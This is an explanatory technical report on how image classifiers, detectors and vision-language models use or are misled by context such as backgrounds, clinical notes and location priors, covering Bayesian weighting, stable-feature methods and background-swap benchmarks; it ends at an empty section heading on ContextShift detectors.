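# How recognition models cope when the context around an object changes

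## What counts as context and how it changes at deployment

Recognition models are computer programs that take an image and report what it shows, such as the species of an animal or the disease on an X-ray. Nearly all of them learn from labelled examples, which include context as well as the object itself. Cows in a photo collection mostly stand on grass, for example, and X-rays reach the radiologist with a doctor's note. A model trained on these examples learns about the grass and the note as well as the cow and the lung.

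Context can help or mislead a recognition model, depending on the picture. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) illustrates both cases with photographs. One shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. Snow usually goes with snow leopards, so a model that relies on the background will tend to misidentify the cat. The other shows a dog beside its owners, and it would be nearly impossible to tell which dog it is if they were cropped out. Anyone who builds a recognition model therefore has to ask when it should use the surroundings.

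### How the models arrive at an answer

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. Its network turns the pixels into a list of scores, one for each label in a fixed list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model's answer is the label with the largest $p_j$, and that $p_j$ is its confidence in the answer. This procedure doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. Any pixel can affect any label's score, so if snow leopards tended to appear with snow in the training pictures, white ground raises the snow leopard score.

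An object detector has to locate objects as well as identify them. According to Oliva and Torralba's 2007 review, *The role of context in object recognition*, the most common method at the time was to slide a window over every position and scale in the image and classify each window as target or background. Current detectors typically produce candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and drop the boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) set this threshold at 0.25 for the five detectors they tested in *ContextShift*. An object's surroundings can still affect its detection, because the network computes the features of each box from a wider area of the image. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a detector can also report nothing, either because no candidate box formed around the object or because the box's confidence was below the threshold.

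A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together. Some VLMs, such as CLIP, do matching: they turn the image and several candidate phrases into lists of numbers and pick the phrase whose numbers lie closest to the image's. Janouskova and colleagues ran CLIP on two pictures, each once whole and once as an object-only input, meaning an image cropped or masked so that little except the object remains. From the crop of a car CLIP answered "plug", with 46% confidence, and from the whole picture "car", with 80%. An apple went the other way. The crop gave "apple" at 99% and the whole picture "tennis ball" at 89%. (They picked both the pictures and the competing labels to make the point, so the pair shows that both failures happen and tells us nothing about how often.)

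Other VLMs write their answer piece by piece, computing each piece from an input that includes any text supplied with the image. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a test built on chest X-rays, gives such models an X-ray and twelve possible labels, lettered A to L, and asks for one letter. The list has no letter for "don't know", and a reply without a valid letter counts as wrong. A sentence from an old report can change the letter a model chooses even when the X-ray stays the same.

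### Kinds of contextual cue

Researchers don't agree on what context is. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, collects several definitions, some of which include the colour and texture of the object itself. Those are too broad for this report, because changing the context would then mean changing the object. Here, a contextual cue means information outside the object or finding that helps to predict its label.

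The most obvious kinds of context are the background and neighbouring objects. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a keyboard in a blurred photograph, which is hard to identify alone but easy once a monitor is visible behind it. Position and scale also carry information, because cars are seldom in the sky and chairs are seldom bigger than people. Zlotnikov and colleagues shrink an object inside an otherwise unchanged scene and count this as a change of context, since it alters how the object relates to everything around it. But a smaller object also has fewer pixels to recognise it by, and they suggest that this lost detail may explain some of the harm to recognition.

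Accompanying text matters most in medicine. Lee and colleagues use the clinical indication (the reason for ordering the scan), the report on an earlier scan and a preliminary note on the current one. They also count arrows drawn on the X-ray itself as context. Earlier images can also serve as context, such as a patient's previous X-ray or a month of frames from one wildlife camera, which can help identify a wildebeest in a blurry shot. Time and place narrow the possibilities before anyone opens the image. Bird classifiers have used date and location this way, since most species are absent from most places for much of the year. For cars, *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists map data, other road users, weather, light and traffic rules, among much else.

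A model that uses snow in the background as context needs only one image. A model that also takes a doctor's note, a map or a laser scan is multimodal, meaning that it combines different kinds of input. An earlier X-ray is a borderline case because it is a second input of the same kind. The difference matters in practice because text and maps can be out of date, or belong to the wrong patient or street, even when the image is fine.

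### Two ways for context to shift

In a context shift, objects look the same at deployment as in training, but the mix of contexts $c$ or their relationship to the label $y$ changes. Either $P(c)$ changes, so familiar contexts become more or less frequent, or $P(y \mid c)$ changes, so the same context goes with different labels.

Suppose 10% of the big-cat pictures in a training set show snow, and 95% of the cats on snow are snow leopards. At a reserve in the Himalayas that starts to use the model, half the pictures show snow, and 95% of the cats on snow are still snow leopards. Only $P(c)$ has changed. There are more snow leopards overall, but snow is as good a clue as before. The model may still make more mistakes because it had few snowy pictures to learn from, and training on more of them would fix that. If a reserve in South Africa uses the model during a cold week, when nearly every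 cat on snow is a cheetah, then $P(y \mid c)$ has changed, and the more weight the model puts on snow, the more often it will be wrong.

The link between snow and snow leopards is then a spurious correlation: an association that holds in the training data and can fail elsewhere. (Theorists call snow an unstable feature for this reason, and the cat's coat a stable one.)

Real tests often mix the two changes. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes such tests as rules for choosing images by some recorded fact. The Waterbirds test uses images in which the background, water or land, doesn't match the type of bird, so it directly tests the relation between context and label. The iWildCam test uses wildlife images from cameras outside the 245 in the training set, and the FMoW test uses satellite images from 2013 onwards. A new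 camera can bring new scenery and a new mix of animals at once, so a drop in accuracy on iWildCam doesn't show which change caused it.

Relying on context can also lead a model to miss an object that is present or report one that is absent. Madras and Zemel use "hard positive" for an object in an unusual context, such as an aeroplane photographed from the inside, with no sky in view. A "hard negative" is a usual context without the object, such as a dinner table covered in plates but with no bowl.

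Several other problems resemble context shift but are distinct from it. Blur, noise and a switch from photographs to cartoons all change how the object itself looks. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the change that does the most harm, whereas nobody chose the South African snow to fool a classifier. Attacks and context shift can overlap, because attackers can make a detector miss objects by altering only the background. An object class that never appeared in training is also a separate problem, because the model's list of labels doesn't include the correct answer. In the snow example, the animal is an ordinary cheetah and the list includes "cheetah".

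All of these count as out-of-distribution in the broad sense that the images come from a different distribution than the training data. Madras and Zemel use the term more narrowly, for inputs from another domain, and call inputs that are merely rare in the training distribution "out-of-context".

### Reliance and robustness

Context reliance is how much a model's answer changes when only the context changes. To measure it, an experimenter needs at least two inputs with the same object and different surroundings, and some way to say how different they are. One way is a compatibility score, which expresses how strongly an object and a scene are associated. Zlotnikov and colleagues compute theirs from how often an object $o$ and a type of scene $s$ occur together in a large photo collection:

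$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,s) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(o,s)}{P(o)\,P(s)}}{-\log P(o,s)}$$

The score runs from −1 for pairs that never occur together to 1 for pairs that always do, with 0 for pairs that occur together as often as expected by chance. It measures association in photographs, so a picture can score high and still look absurd.

Context robustness means staying correct when context misleads while still benefiting from context that informs. Low reliance on context is easy to achieve and isn't the goal. Lee and colleagues test for robustness with matched pairs, in which the model sees the same X-ray with either reliable context, which agrees with the true label, or misleading context, which plausibly points to a wrong one. They break the skill into four parts: recognising what is in the image, understanding the context, detecting whether the two agree, and deciding which should take priority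 if they don't. An ordinary accuracy test on images alone mostly measures the first part.

Their main measure is the switch-to-wrong rate. Take the cases that a model answers correctly from the image alone, add context, and count the share that it now gets wrong:

$$\text{switch-to-wrong rate} = \frac{\text{cases right from the image alone and wrong with context}}{\text{cases right from the image alone}}$$

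A model that ignores all context has a switch-to-wrong rate of zero, because changing the context never changes its answer. But it also cannot use context when that would help, such as for the dog with its owners or an X-ray where the patient's history would settle a doubtful shadow. The rate does not reflect this loss, because it covers only cases the model already gets right, and context helps mostly with the cases it gets wrong. So a low switch-to-wrong rate means little without a measure of how much the same model gains from reliable context.

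### From aid to shortcut, and partway back

Psychologists studied how context helps human vision long before engineers took up the subject. In an experiment by Palmer in 1975, people identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen counter, and did worse when object and scene clashed. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, then described five ways in which an object can fit a scene. A fire hydrant would violate one of them if it floated in the air, let the building behind it show through, appeared in a kitchen, stood on top of a mailbox, or was larger than a building. Subjects saw each scene for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether a named object was at a marked spot. They were slower and less accurate when that object violated the scene, except when the background showed through it. Normally placed objects in the same scene were as easy to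 detect as they were in scenes without a violation.

Critics of the early work reasonably objected that someone who glimpses a kitchen may say "bread" because it is a sensible guess there, without seeing the bread any better. Later experimenters therefore had people type in the name of whatever they saw. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, report that the advantage for fitting scenes remains with this method and that guessing can't explain it. In their own experiment, though, the gap came mainly from clashing scenes, which lowered accuracy compared with scrambled backgrounds. Fitting scenes did not significantly raise it, although an earlier study from the same group had found both effects. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, asked people to report details such as how far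 open a laptop was, and found the same imbalance when they compared types of scene. The type of scene explained only about 0.2% of the variation in error.

Context can still be useful when the view is poor. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) used low-resolution images and hid the object from some viewers. People who saw only the context did about as well as people who saw only the object. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they are consistent with the idea that context helps most when the object itself is hard to make out.

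Early computer vision research treated context as a help to recognition. Oliva and Torralba recommended summarising the "gist" of a whole scene with a few crude statistics and using it to predict which objects were likely and where. *Using the Forest* joined such a summary to an object detector. Researchers became more wary of context with large neural networks, which learned to use it without being designed to and relied on it too much. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman cite what became a stock example, a cow in the ocean, which can fool a recognition network. Researchers came to see background as a "shortcut", a pattern that works on the training data and lets the network get by without learning the object properly, and much research went into removing it.

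Janouskova and colleagues object that this work treats nearly every regular pairing of object and background as spurious, and therefore harmful. They cite an experiment in which Taesiri and colleagues trained one classifier on objects alone and another on backgrounds alone, using part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong, so ignoring backgrounds would discard a lot of useful information. But the training and test pictures paired objects with backgrounds in the same ways, and a deployed model may meet different pairings, such as the cheetah in the snow.

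## When context should count, in theory

Probability theory provides an exact rule for how much weight a model should give to context. But applying it requires knowing how often the object appears in each context, and those frequencies can change after training.

### Weighing context with Bayes' rule

Let $y$ mean that the object is present and $\bar y$ that it is absent. Let $a$ stand for appearance and $c$ for context. Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In odds form, Bayes' rule is then:

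$$\frac{P(y\mid a,c)}{P(\bar y\mid a,c)} \;=\; \frac{P(y\mid c)}{P(\bar y\mid c)} \times \frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a\mid \bar y)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how likely the object is in this context before anyone looks at it. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more common this appearance is when the object is there than when it isn't.

A hypothetical detector scans street photographs region by region. It fires on 80% of the regions that contain a pedestrian and on 4% of the others, so a firing has a likelihood ratio of 20. In the middle of a block, 1% of regions contain a pedestrian, and a firing raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, or a 17% chance. Near crossings, 10% of regions contain a pedestrian, and a firing on what could be identical pixels raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, or a 69% chance.

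Counting regions gives the same result. Of 1,000 mid-block regions, 10 contain a pedestrian, and the detector fires on 8 of those. It also fires on about 40 of the other 990, so only 8 of its roughly 48 detections are correct. Of 1,000 regions near crossings, it fires on 80 of the 100 with a pedestrian and on 36 of the 900 without, so 80 of its 116 detections are correct.

The formula assumes that appearance and context are independent given the label. The detector must therefore fire on 80% of pedestrians and 4% of other regions in every location. The 4% could easily be too low mid-block if the tree trunks and posts there look like people. If the rate there were 8%, the likelihood ratio would drop to 10, and the probability of a pedestrian after a firing would be 9% instead of 17%.

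The assumption can also fail because detectors already use some of the image around each box. A detector may be more likely to report a detection beside a painted crossing, and multiplying its output by a prior for crossings would then count the same evidence twice.

Species recognition applies the rule fairly directly. *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019) describes taking a prior over species for each location from the training records and adding it to an unchanged image classifier. In *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) trained a prior on place and time, and they report a large improvement from combining it with image classifiers. Their records contain only sightings, so they had to model where photographers go as well as where animals live.

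### False alarms, stale priors and the cost of a miss

A system that ignores context and reports every firing would find 88 of the 110 pedestrians in the example's 2,000 regions and raise about 76 false alarms, more than half of them mid-block. False alarms add up when a system looks for many kinds of object. *Using the Forest* gives an example in which each detector raises one false alarm every ten images. With 1,000 object classes, that makes 100 false alarms per image. The paper attributes the problem to "myopic" detectors, which look only at local features.

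A system that uses the right priors and reports a pedestrian whenever one is more likely than not would keep firings near crossings (69% likely to be a pedestrian) and drop those mid-block (17%). It would avoid 40 false alarms but miss 8 more pedestrians, so misses and false alarms together would fall from about 98 to 66. But it would never report anyone crossing mid-block, which might be acceptable when sorting photographs but would be dangerous in a car.

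The trouble is the 50% threshold, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss costs $C_M$, a false alarm costs $C_F$ and the chance of a pedestrian is $p$, staying silent costs $p\,C_M$ on average and reporting costs $(1-p)\,C_F$. Reporting is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so a mid-block firing at 17% is well worth reporting. SLDS LMU, a statistics group at the University of Munich, teaches the general rule as the minimum expected cost principle and notes that the less probable class can be the better choice. One could instead try to make training reflect how bad each error is by changing the share of negative examples, but moving the threshold is more direct. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) proves how much to change that share when there are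 two classes, but argues that doing so has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian methods produce.

Priors also go out of date. Suppose a bus stop opens mid-block and the share of regions with a pedestrian there rises from 1% to 10%. When the detector fires, the probability that a pedestrian is present is now 69%, but a system with the old prior still computes 17%. With a 50% threshold, it discards 80 correct detections in every 1,000 regions. With the 5% threshold, it reports all 80, so setting the threshold by the harm a miss would do also gives some protection against an outdated prior. But if the stored prior were 0.1%, the system would compute 2% and report nothing, even with the 5% threshold.

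A prior of zero is worse still, because no likelihood ratio can raise it. *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* describes a "whitelist" of this kind, which offers only labels people have already recorded in that city or zoo. If a species strays into a new city, the system can't name it, no matter how clear the photograph is.

### Stable and unstable features

Bayes' rule calls for $P(y \mid c)$ as it is at deployment, and often nobody knows it. One response is to drop every feature whose relation to the label might change. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, define such features in terms of environments, meaning settings such as different hospitals or cameras that each produce their own distribution of data. A feature $X_S$ is stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment $e$:

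$$P(Y \mid X_S, e) = P(Y \mid X_S)$$

A feature $X_U$ is unstable if $P(Y \mid X_U, e)$ depends on $e$.

Under this definition, a feature can be unstable even if it depends only on the object. The pedestrian detector fires at the same rates everywhere, but when it fires, the chance that a pedestrian is present is 17% in one place and 69% in another. Appearance is stable in this sense only if it determines the label completely, the object is equally common everywhere, or some other coincidence keeps the probabilities equal. Methods that start from "stable" features therefore assume more than that the object looks the same.

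The argument for using only stable features is about the worst case. If future environments can change the relation between an unstable feature and the label in any way, some will reverse it, and a model that relies on the feature will then do very badly. Zuo and Wang (2026) state the argument formally in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. If a predictor has access to all the direct causes of an outcome, nothing unmeasured confounds them, and shifts don't change the process that produces the outcome, then using only those causes gives the lowest possible worst-case squared error.

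The standard illustration uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green, which the model has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so shape predicts the label correctly at most 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is more accurate than that in training but usually predicts the wrong label in the test environment. An ordinary classifier, which minimises average training error, got 27.9% right in the test environment. A classifier trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training environment, got 69.7%.

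But colour still carries information in the test environment, because reversing a cue that is wrong 90% of the time makes it right 90% of the time. A classifier trained on labelled test images reached 89.9% accuracy. Discarding colour therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even in an environment chosen to make colour misleading.

On real data, stable features often give no advantage. Zuo and Wang cite several studies in which predictors limited to causal or invariant inputs fail to beat ordinary training, even when test environments differ a lot from training ones. They also cite a reply from Salaudeen and colleagues, who argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts never break the correlations it relies on. Both can be true, and together they suggest that the value of discarding a cue depends mostly on which shifts actually happen, which the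 worst-case guarantee does not take into account.

### Learning the new meaning of a cue without labels

Eastwood and colleagues designed Stable Feature Boosting to recover the lost 20 points without labels from the new environment. The method uses the stable features to infer how the unstable ones relate to the labels there.

Training produces a set of stable features, a set of unstable features and a classifier for the stable set. The designer then calibrates this classifier so that the predictions it makes with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. In a new environment, the method needs a batch of unlabelled images and goes through four steps.

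1. The stable classifier gives each image a probability, and the method draws a provisional label, or pseudo-label, from it. If the shape of a digit gives "high" (5–9) a 75% chance, the pseudo-label is "high" with probability 75%.
2. A second classifier learns to predict these pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone, here colour. It has to work alone, because the stable classifier already predicts its own pseudo-labels as well as anything can, and joint training would give colour no weight.
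3. A correction turns the second classifier's predictions of pseudo-labels into predictions of true labels.
4. A formula combines the corrected predictions with the stable ones.

The correction is the clever part. Let $\hat Y$ be the pseudo-label, $\epsilon_1$ the chance that it is right when the true label is 1, and $\epsilon_0$ the chance that it is right when the true label is 0. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

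For coloured digits with equally common classes, a pseudo-label is right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Suppose that 60% of the red digits in the new environment get the pseudo-label "high". That looks like a weak association, but the formula gives $(0.60 + 0.625 - 1)/(0.625 + 0.625 - 1) = 0.90$, so 90% of red digits really are high. Running it forwards confirms this. If 90% are high, the share with a "high" pseudo-label is $0.9 \times 0.625 + 0.1 \times 0.375 = 0.60$. (These numbers are a worked illustration, not results from the paper.)

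The stable classifier's own probabilities give $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ without true labels, as long as it is calibrated. Even if the classifier is poor, $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1$ exceeds 1 when it does any better than chance, and enough unlabelled images will then reveal how colour relates to the label. In principle, the colour classifier can end up more accurate than the shape classifier used to train it. But when the shape classifier is weak, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of four in the example.

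To combine the two predictions, the method multiplies their odds and divides by the overall odds of the label:

$$\text{odds}(Y \mid X_S, X_U) = \frac{\text{odds}(Y \mid X_S) \times \text{odds}(Y \mid X_U)}{\text{odds}(Y)}$$

The division is needed because each prediction already includes how common the label is, and multiplying alone would count that twice. This is another form of Bayes' rule from the pedestrian example. Context supplies the prior, $\text{odds}(Y \mid X_U)$, and the rest of the formula is the likelihood ratio of the stable features. The method therefore replaces an outdated prior with a current one.

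Suppose a red digit has the shape of a low one. Colour gives odds of 9 to 1 for "high" and shape gives 3 to 1 against, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 for "high". Colour outweighs shape in every such conflict, so the best classifier in this environment follows colour alone. Shape was needed only to find out which colour goes with which class.

On the coloured digits, the method got 70.6% right before adapting and 88.1% after, close to the 89.9% of the classifier trained on labelled test images. The correction and the calibration both contributed. A version without either got 78.0%, one with both got 84.9%, and repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels supplied the rest. (The theoretical guarantee covers a single round, so the repeats are justified only by the fact that they worked.)

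Eastwood and colleagues also varied how well colour matched the label, from perfect agreement to perfect reversal. With ordinary training, accuracy fell steadily from 97.5% to 7.6% across that range. Stable Feature Boosting scored about 100% at one end, 99% at the other, and close to 70% in the middle, where colour doesn't help predict the label. A context-robust model should behave this way. In the middle, the method scored at most about two points below IRM.

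The adaptation uses no test labels, but the researchers chose their training settings with labelled images from the test environment, which someone deploying such a model would not have. They call the practice far from ideal but hard to avoid on this dataset, and earlier work did the same.

### When appearance and context aren't independent

The correction uses a single pseudo-label accuracy for each class and applies it in every context. This is valid if stable and unstable features are independent given the label, the same assumption that Bayes' rule needed. In recognition, that assumption will often be false. For instance, pale fur is hard to see against snow, so a classifier that uses only the animal's appearance may well make more mistakes on snowy pictures.

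Suppose we change the digit example so that pseudo-labels are right 55% of the time on red digits and more often on green ones, with the average still at 62.5%. If 90% of red digits are high, 54% will have the pseudo-label "high", and the correction turns this into 66% instead of 90%. Colour is still useful after the correction, but the method gives it far too little weight.

The error can be worse than a wrong weight. Eastwood and colleagues construct two problems with identical unlabelled data and opposite answers. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. In the first problem, the label is 1 only when both flips are 1. In the second, it is 1 only when $X_S = 1$ and $X_U = 0$. In both problems, the label is never 1 when $X_S = 0$ and is 1 half the time when $X_S = 1$. So a method given this relation between $X_S$ and the label, along with any number of unlabelled pairs,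 still can't determine which value of $X_U$ goes with a label of 1.

They also tested the method on artificial data that break the assumption, and it still did well, scoring 88.6% after adapting, up from 74.9% before. They suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that the method needs less than full independence. Another possibility is that the assumption held for the features the network learned. In these data $X_U$ is a noisy copy of the label that gets flipped whenever $X_S = 1$. A network that sees both inputs can undo the flip and recover a feature that is independent of $X_S$ given the label. If the network learned to do this, the test is weak evidence of how the method performs when the assumption fails.

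Results on real images are more modest. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting added two to three points in each style, though a change of style isn't a context shift. On Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from five hospitals, the method got 90.3% and ordinary training 90.2%. Careful tuning had already raised ordinary training from about 70% in an earlier paper. Eastwood and colleagues point out that their method can be expected to help only where enforcing stability helps, which it didn't on Camelyon17.

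### Choosing cues environment by environment

Stable Feature Boosting needs a stable feature to start from. There may not be one if something that affects the outcome is missing from the data, and this is the case that Zuo and Wang study. They work with tables of numbers rather than images, but the problem carries over to any object that is partly hidden or blurred. Their main example is

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

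where $C_1$, $C_2$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from $C_2$ and $X$, without seeing $C_1$. Loosely, $C_2$ is the visible part of the object, $C_1$ is the part that the image fails to show, and $X$ is a contextual cue. $X$ doesn't cause $Y$, but it carries information about $C_1$, which makes it a proxy.

The short calculation below shows how useful the proxy is. It is simplified, and its figures are not from the paper. It fits each predictor on data without any shift, whereas Zuo and Wang fit theirs on a pool of shifted environments.

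Without $X$, the best prediction of $Y$ is $C_2$. The error is $C_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, and its mean square is $1 + 1 = 2$.

With $X$, the predictor can compute $X + C_2 = C_1 + \varepsilon_X$, a noisy reading of the missing variable. Half the variance of this reading is noise, so the best estimate of $C_1$ is half the reading. The prediction becomes $C_2 + \tfrac12(X + C_2)$ and the error becomes

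$$\tfrac12 C_1 - \tfrac12 \varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$$

with a mean square of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 1 = 1.5$. The proxy removes a quarter of the error.

If $X$ gains independent noise of variance $d^2$ at deployment, the predictor still gives $X$ a weight of one half, so the noise adds $d^2/4$ to the error. The total is $1.5 + d^2/4$, which passes 2 when $d^2 = 2$, or $d \approx 1.4$. Beyond that point the predictor would do better without the proxy.

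| Noise added to $X$ ($d$) | Error without $X$ | Error with $X$, old weight | Error with $X$, best new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.50 | 1.94 |

The last column gives the error if someone refits the weight on $X$ after the shift. This error is always below 2. Even a very noisy proxy helps a little at the right weight, and all the harm comes from keeping the old weight.

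When trained on the paper's pooled data, the predictor gives $X$ slightly less weight, because that data already includes noisy versions of $X$, and the crossing is closer to $d = 2$. Other shifts never make the proxy harmful in this model. Extra noise in $C_2$ leaves the comparison unchanged, and a shift in the mean of $C_1$ makes the proxy more valuable, because $X$ is the only input that reflects it.

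That last shift also undermines the search for stable features. When the mean of $C_1$ moves, the average of $Y$ for a given $C_2$ moves with it, so $C_2$ isn't stable even though it is a cause of $Y$. No combination of $C_2$ and $X$ is stable either, so a method that uses only stable features predicts a constant.

Environment-adaptive covariate selection, Zuo and Wang's method, chooses which inputs to use in each environment. It first fits one predictor for every candidate set of inputs, using the pooled labelled training data. For each training environment, it then computes a summary that needs no labels, such as the spread of $C_2$ and $X$ and the correlation between them, and measures how well each predictor performs there. From these summaries and performance results, it learns a rule for picking a predictor based on a summary. At deployment, it computes the summary from an unlabelled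 batch of data from the new environment and uses the rule to pick a predictor.

In the simulation, with test environments spread evenly over the three kinds of shift, the method had a mean squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for the cautious policy of using only the known cause. Two of the three kinds of shift leave the proxy intact, however, and a mix with more shifts that break it would have narrowed the cautious policy's large deficit. The method also needs training environments in which proxies fail. When no training environment contained a shift, it did no better than always using the proxy, and with few environments and very noisy training outcomes it did worse.

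Zuo and Wang compare their method, which switches inputs on and off, with a more flexible one that adjusts every weight to the environment. In the basic simulation, the flexible method had the lower error (1.81 against 2.11), as expected from the last column of the table. But it had more to learn, and when eight irrelevant inputs were added, its error rose to 3.02, while the simpler method's rose only to 2.15.

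Their two tests on real data support the same conclusion. For hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment, the errors were 30.37 for the flexible method, 33.78 for input selection and 35.08 for ordinary regression. A method that accepts only invariant inputs found none, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. For incomes across US states, both adaptive methods were within about half a percent of ordinary regression. With a cruder summary of each state, the flexible method's error on Alaska, which lay far outside the range of the training states, was 24.11, against 0.78 for ordinary regression. Input selection, which can do no worse than the worst of the fixed predictors it chooses among, had an error of 0.89.

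Both this method and Stable Feature Boosting need a batch of cases from the new environment. A wildlife camera collects one within weeks, but a radiologist with a single X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital can't use either method to decide whether to trust the note that came with it.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Even an unlimited batch may not be enough. Suppose that $X$ varies more in the new environment. The extra variation could be noise in $X$ itself, which makes the proxy less useful, or it could come from $C_1$, which also affects $Y$ and makes the proxy more useful. Zuo and Wang show that the two shifts produce the same distribution of $C_2$ and $X$, so no rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases.

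With extra variance of 4, the earlier simplified predictor that keeps the proxy has an error of 2.5 whichever shift has happened. The one that drops the proxy has an error of 2 if the noise is in $X$ and 6 if the variation comes from $C_1$. Someone with no idea which shift has happened should keep the proxy, since wrongly dropping it adds 3.5 to the error and wrongly keeping it adds only 0.5. Someone who knows that the hidden cause can't have changed should drop it.

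In Zuo and Wang's simulation of such pairs, their method chose each set of inputs equally often under both shifts, and its error fell between those of the two fixed policies. The flexible method has the same limit because it uses the same summary. Stable Feature Boosting doesn't solve the problem either, because its guarantee assumes a stable feature, and there isn't one once $C_1$ can change. Information from outside the batch, such as some labelled cases from the new environment or knowledge of which changes are possible there, can settle which inputs to use.

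## Experiments that change the surroundings and keep the object

The most direct way to measure how much a model relies on context is to edit the picture. An experimenter cuts out an object along its outline, puts it on a different background or on none, and runs the same model on the original and edited images. The object's pixels stay the same, so if the model's answer changes, the new surroundings are the most likely cause.

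An object pasted onto a new background can have a hard edge, light from the wrong side or no shadow, and these flaws may cause a model to make mistakes whatever the background shows. A good experiment therefore also includes pictures with the same flaws and a background that suits the object.

A heat map of the pixels that most influenced an answer can mislead, though drawing one may seem easier than changing the surroundings. In an example from *Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024), a standard classifier favoured labels such as "lakeside" for a picture of a sofa beside a lake, yet the heat map for its top answer highlighted the sofa.

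### Background swaps on ImageNet-9

The best-known early test of this kind is ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2021. It groups 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones and shows each object in several settings. Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another picture of its own class, and Mixed-Rand uses a background from a random class. Both involve pasting, so the accuracy gap between them measures the harm from a wrong background better than the gap between Mixed-Rand and the original images does.

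The first five rows below are from Adhikari and Mopuri. The last three are from *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026), which compared three ways of training an image network on captioned pictures, with the same architecture and training data for each. All figures are percentages of correct answers, except the last column, which is a difference in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Cost of wrong background |
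|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-9 | 95.8 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer | 96.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 5.6 |
| InfoNCE (CLIP's method) | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

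ResNet-50 loses 12.1 points between the original and Mixed-Rand, but it already loses 6.3 points on Mixed-Same. So about half of the total drop is not caused by the background belonging to the wrong class.

Adhikari and Mopuri suggest that models trained on broader data rely less on context. The two versions of ResNet-50 fit that pattern, but EfficientNet doesn't. It was trained on a much larger collection of images, yet its average loss over four kinds of background change was 15.0 points, about the same as the 14.9 of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9.

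They also degraded the original background with fog, snow, blur, noise or coarse pixels, without touching the object. ResNet-50 lost only 2.5 points on average, compared with 10.0 when the background changed or disappeared. What the background depicts seems to matter more than its quality. A sharp object on a pixelated background also has a visible border, so the small loss suggests that borders alone do limited damage.

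Kuhn and colleagues report that their own method, LeVLJEPA, lost the least between the original and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, against 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE), which they take as consistent with a more object-focused network. The last column of the table gives weaker support, because SigLIP and LeVLJEPA lose about the same amount once both pictures involve pasting. LeVLJEPA's advantage over SigLIP comes entirely from the step from the original to Mixed-Same, where it may just be less affected by pasting.

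Their losses are larger than those of most models in the upper rows, but the comparison is rough. Adhikari and Mopuri used only images in which context fills more than 30% of the pixels, and most of their classifiers were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Kuhn and colleagues trained a new nine-class classifier on the original pictures, so it could learn from the backgrounds too.

### Five detectors in ContextShift

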